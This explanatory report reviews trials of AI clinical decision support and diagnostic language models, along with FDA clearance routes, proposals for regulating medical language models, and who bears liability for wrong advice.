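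After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is possible. The officers with the tool wrote better notes and more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. They were slightly less likely to identify patients at risk of type 2 diabetes, but that could be chance, because the researchers compared many outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons.

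An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious alert. It considered 91.8% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, and the panel judged that 71.6% of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Better advice alone would therefore have made a limited difference.

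An earlier study of 39,849 visits in the same network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), found fewer clinical errors when clinicians had an almost identical tool. The two results are compatible because most patients in primary care recover whether or not their notes contain a mistake, so a study needs far more patients to detect an effect on health than an effect on errors. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations showing that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

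Smaller trials used written cases instead of real patients. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with a language model and 74% without one. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain among 68 medical students: 77.5% of those with a model put the correct diagnosis first, compared with 32.4% of those without. Experienced doctors may have had less to gain or trusted their first idea more.

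### Why a good exam score doesn't establish safety in use

A patient's message often leaves out relevant facts that an exam question would include. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

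The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when researchers gave them the full scenario. In conversations with participants, they named one in only 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, often because participants left out symptoms. Fewer than 34.5% of participants included a relevant condition in their own answer, so roughly half didn't list one even when the model had mentioned it. The models also suggested more wrong conditions than right ones, and participants were little better at choosing between them.

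The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used a model. Participants who used a model were also no better than the control group at choosing what to do. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage to a model in very similar words. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

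Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these failures. Scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well participants did, and in some scenarios a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by another language model, also did better than the real participants. The three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions, but only a study with real users could establish whether they do.

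The retinopathy trials avoided most of this problem because novices operated the systems. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a trial in which ordinary patients describe their own symptoms and researchers record what the patients do next.

### A broad model cleared for one task

Some companies build a narrow device on a broad model, and the FDA has cleared at least one such product for reading images. In September 2026, DeepHealth announced clearance of its Chest XRay software. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that the company trained a foundation model (a broad model that developers can adapt to many tasks) on large numbers of chest X-rays. The cleared product marks four categories of findings: nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), abnormalities in the center of the chest, and problems in the space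 around the lungs, such as a collapsed lung.

A broad underlying model doesn't widen the clearance. DeepHealth expects the model to speed up development of new findings, but adding one would change the device and require another clearance or an authorised change plan. In Europe, a CE-marked version of the product analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year.

DeepHealth's product is also assistive. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes it as an aid to the person reading the X-ray. The product is therefore a good precedent for clearing a device built on a foundation model, but a weak one for letting such a device decide alone. In addition, its model was trained on X-rays rather than on general text and pictures.

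A company could follow the same route in retinopathy by training MedGemma or a general image model further on retinal photographs, limiting the output to the usual three results, testing it against reading-center grades and applying for clearance with an existing system as the predicate. In that application, the model's ability to discuss other diseases would be a risk for the company to control, since staff might use the software for those diseases.

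### Has the FDA authorised a device that writes its own medical text?

No cleared device is known to generate its own medical findings or advice. This is consistent with the federal health department's statement in September 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI device. The insulin app UpDoc comes closest, using a language model to talk to patients but fixed software to calculate the dose.

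The consultancy Innolitics argues in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that such a design shifts the main risk from the model inventing a dose to the model misunderstanding what a patient reports and passing the wrong glucose reading to the calculator. Because the FDA's summary doesn't mention the language model, outsiders can't tell how UpDoc handles updates to it.

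Products that draft radiology reports have output closer to free text. Cognita's chest X-ray software, which writes an initial report for a radiologist, received the FDA's breakthrough designation in early 2026 (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*). Aidoc's First Read software has the same designation. The designation gives a company more contact with the FDA and faster review, but not permission to sell the product. Cognita's preliminary data suggested that radiologists worked 18% more efficiently with the software. The FDA would also have to consider how often radiologists miss mistakes in the drafts.

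### Proposals for regulating medical language models

Regulators could require device authorisation for each medical use of a general-purpose model, which is how US law already treats a product that its maker sells for a medical purpose and that no exclusion covers. UpDoc and Chest XRay show that companies can get narrow products authorised this way. The objection is that a general model has too many uses to test one by one. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the FDA says in its discussion paper that testing every possible input may be unreasonable.

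The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include model developers and device companies, warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. This concern is fair for low-risk advice, where a trial for each use would cost more than it was worth. It is much weaker for a task such as retinopathy screening, because researchers can check the system's output against a definite answer and several small companies have already run the trials.

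In the medical journal JAMA in 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a framework for licensing models as states license doctors. The FDA cites it in support of its own idea, which Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) describes as a "competency-based approach". A device would first take a set of standard tests. According to Innolitics, these could cover whether it recognises emergencies, stays within its purpose during long conversations, admits uncertainty and calculates doses correctly. Refusing too many reasonable requests would also count as a failure.

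Passing these tests wouldn't be enough. The company would also have to confirm the results by one of five methods:

- running the device on past patient records
- running it in a clinic while hiding its answers from staff
- testing it with actors trained to play patients
- having clinicians judge its answers in real cases
- carrying out a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial

The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study. That would be a lower standard than the retinopathy companies met, since all four ran prospective trials. Bean and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about testing with actors or past records instead. A trained actor may describe symptoms more completely than a worried patient would, and past records contain facts that a clinician has already collected.

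The comparison with doctors also has limits. Doctors are licensed after years of supervised practice, and a bad doctor harms only their own patients, while a model's mistake can recur in every clinic that uses it. Lenz, the regulatory specialist, makes the more practical objection that the proposed tests amount to the verification and validation device makers already do, and that the FDA hasn't explained how companies should set the pass marks.

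The FDA suggests that the pass mark could be the performance of a panel of clinicians or of a "median clinician". In retinopathy, that would be a low standard, because ophthalmologists looking directly at the retina miss many cases. A system could match them and still miss far more disease than IDx-DR does.

Innolitics, a consultancy, wants the FDA to accept less evidence before sale in return for continuous monitoring afterwards. It argues that a trial tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells its services to device companies, which would save money under this arrangement. The FDA has asked for views on the idea, but Lenz says the agency has been reluctant to make this trade for other devices.

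The FDA is already trying a version of this. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a summary of a report by the news outlet STAT, describes a pilot in which four companies (Cadence, Dexcom, Limbic and SonderMind) can offer digital health products without the usual authorisation if they send the agency data on how the products perform. Critics say the companies largely define their own safety limits.

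Missed retinopathy is hard to detect through monitoring, because even Google's quarterly checks in India include few serious cases. Clinicians reviewing a language model's answers would find problems sooner. If 4.2% of answers were unsafe, the same as the rate of serious alerts in Kenya, a sample of 400 would contain about 17. If the rate doubled, the sample would contain about 34, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. But reviewers who see only the conversation won't know whether the patient left out a symptom or ignored good advice.

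One option is to leave the judgment to clinicians, as Congress did for some software when it excluded decision support whose basis a health professional can check from the definition of a medical device. This keeps useful reference tools cheap and available, and it leaves the decision to someone who can examine the patient. The evidence is mixed on how well this safeguard works. The physicians in the 2024 trial gained little from a model that outperformed them, and clinicians in Kenya often disregarded good advice. Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that the tool had harmed patients, but their trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

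Clinician review also doesn't help in the settings autonomous retinopathy systems are meant for, because a primary care doctor who can't read a retinal photograph can't check a language model's interpretation of it. Device authorisation seems clearly better there than relying on the doctor's review.

These positions can overlap. The American Medical Association wants the FDA's oversight to depend on risk. A sensible version of this might require a full trial for software that, like retinopathy software, acts on its own and gives answers that can be checked. It might use standard tests and reviews of sampled answers for software that gives professionals lower-risk advice.

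### Who answers for wrong advice?

Under the usual terms of use for general chatbots, the person who relied on the answer bears most of the risk. Such terms typically state that the output may be wrong and is not a substitute for professional advice, provide no warranty and limit what the company will pay. A patient who followed bad advice at home would have to challenge those terms or bring a claim they don't cover, such as one under consumer protection law. The state lawsuits against OpenAI may test how far a company can rely on such terms.

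If a clinician used the chatbot, the injured patient would probably sue the clinician or the clinic, because they owed the patient a duty of care and the patient never agreed to the chatbot's terms. The clinic could then try to recover any damages it paid from the developer, but its contract with the developer would often prevent this. A hospital that negotiates its own contract may get better terms. McGuireWoods advises organisations that deploy clinical AI to handle human oversight and state rules on the practice of medicine themselves.

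The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability for diagnostic errors, which is easier for a company that knows its product's error rate and controls how clinics use it. Such a company can estimate the cost of missing 13% of cases of one disease. The developer of a general model doesn't know which medical questions people will ask or how often its answers will be wrong, so a similar promise would be close to unlimited. Restricting a model to one tested use would make it easier to insure and to clear.

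Vaidya reports that provider groups argue developers should be responsible for generative AI devices because developers are best placed to evaluate them. For a device built on another company's model, "developer" could mean either company. The FDA's approach suggests that the device's manufacturer would be responsible. But if an unannounced change to the underlying model caused an error, the manufacturer would want the model's supplier to pay, and whether the supplier had to would depend on their contract.

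The pass mark could also affect liability. If the FDA accepted a device because it performed as well as a median clinician, its maker might argue that an error such a clinician would also have made is not a defect. Digital Health Insights notes that it is unclear how this standard would fit with legal liability.
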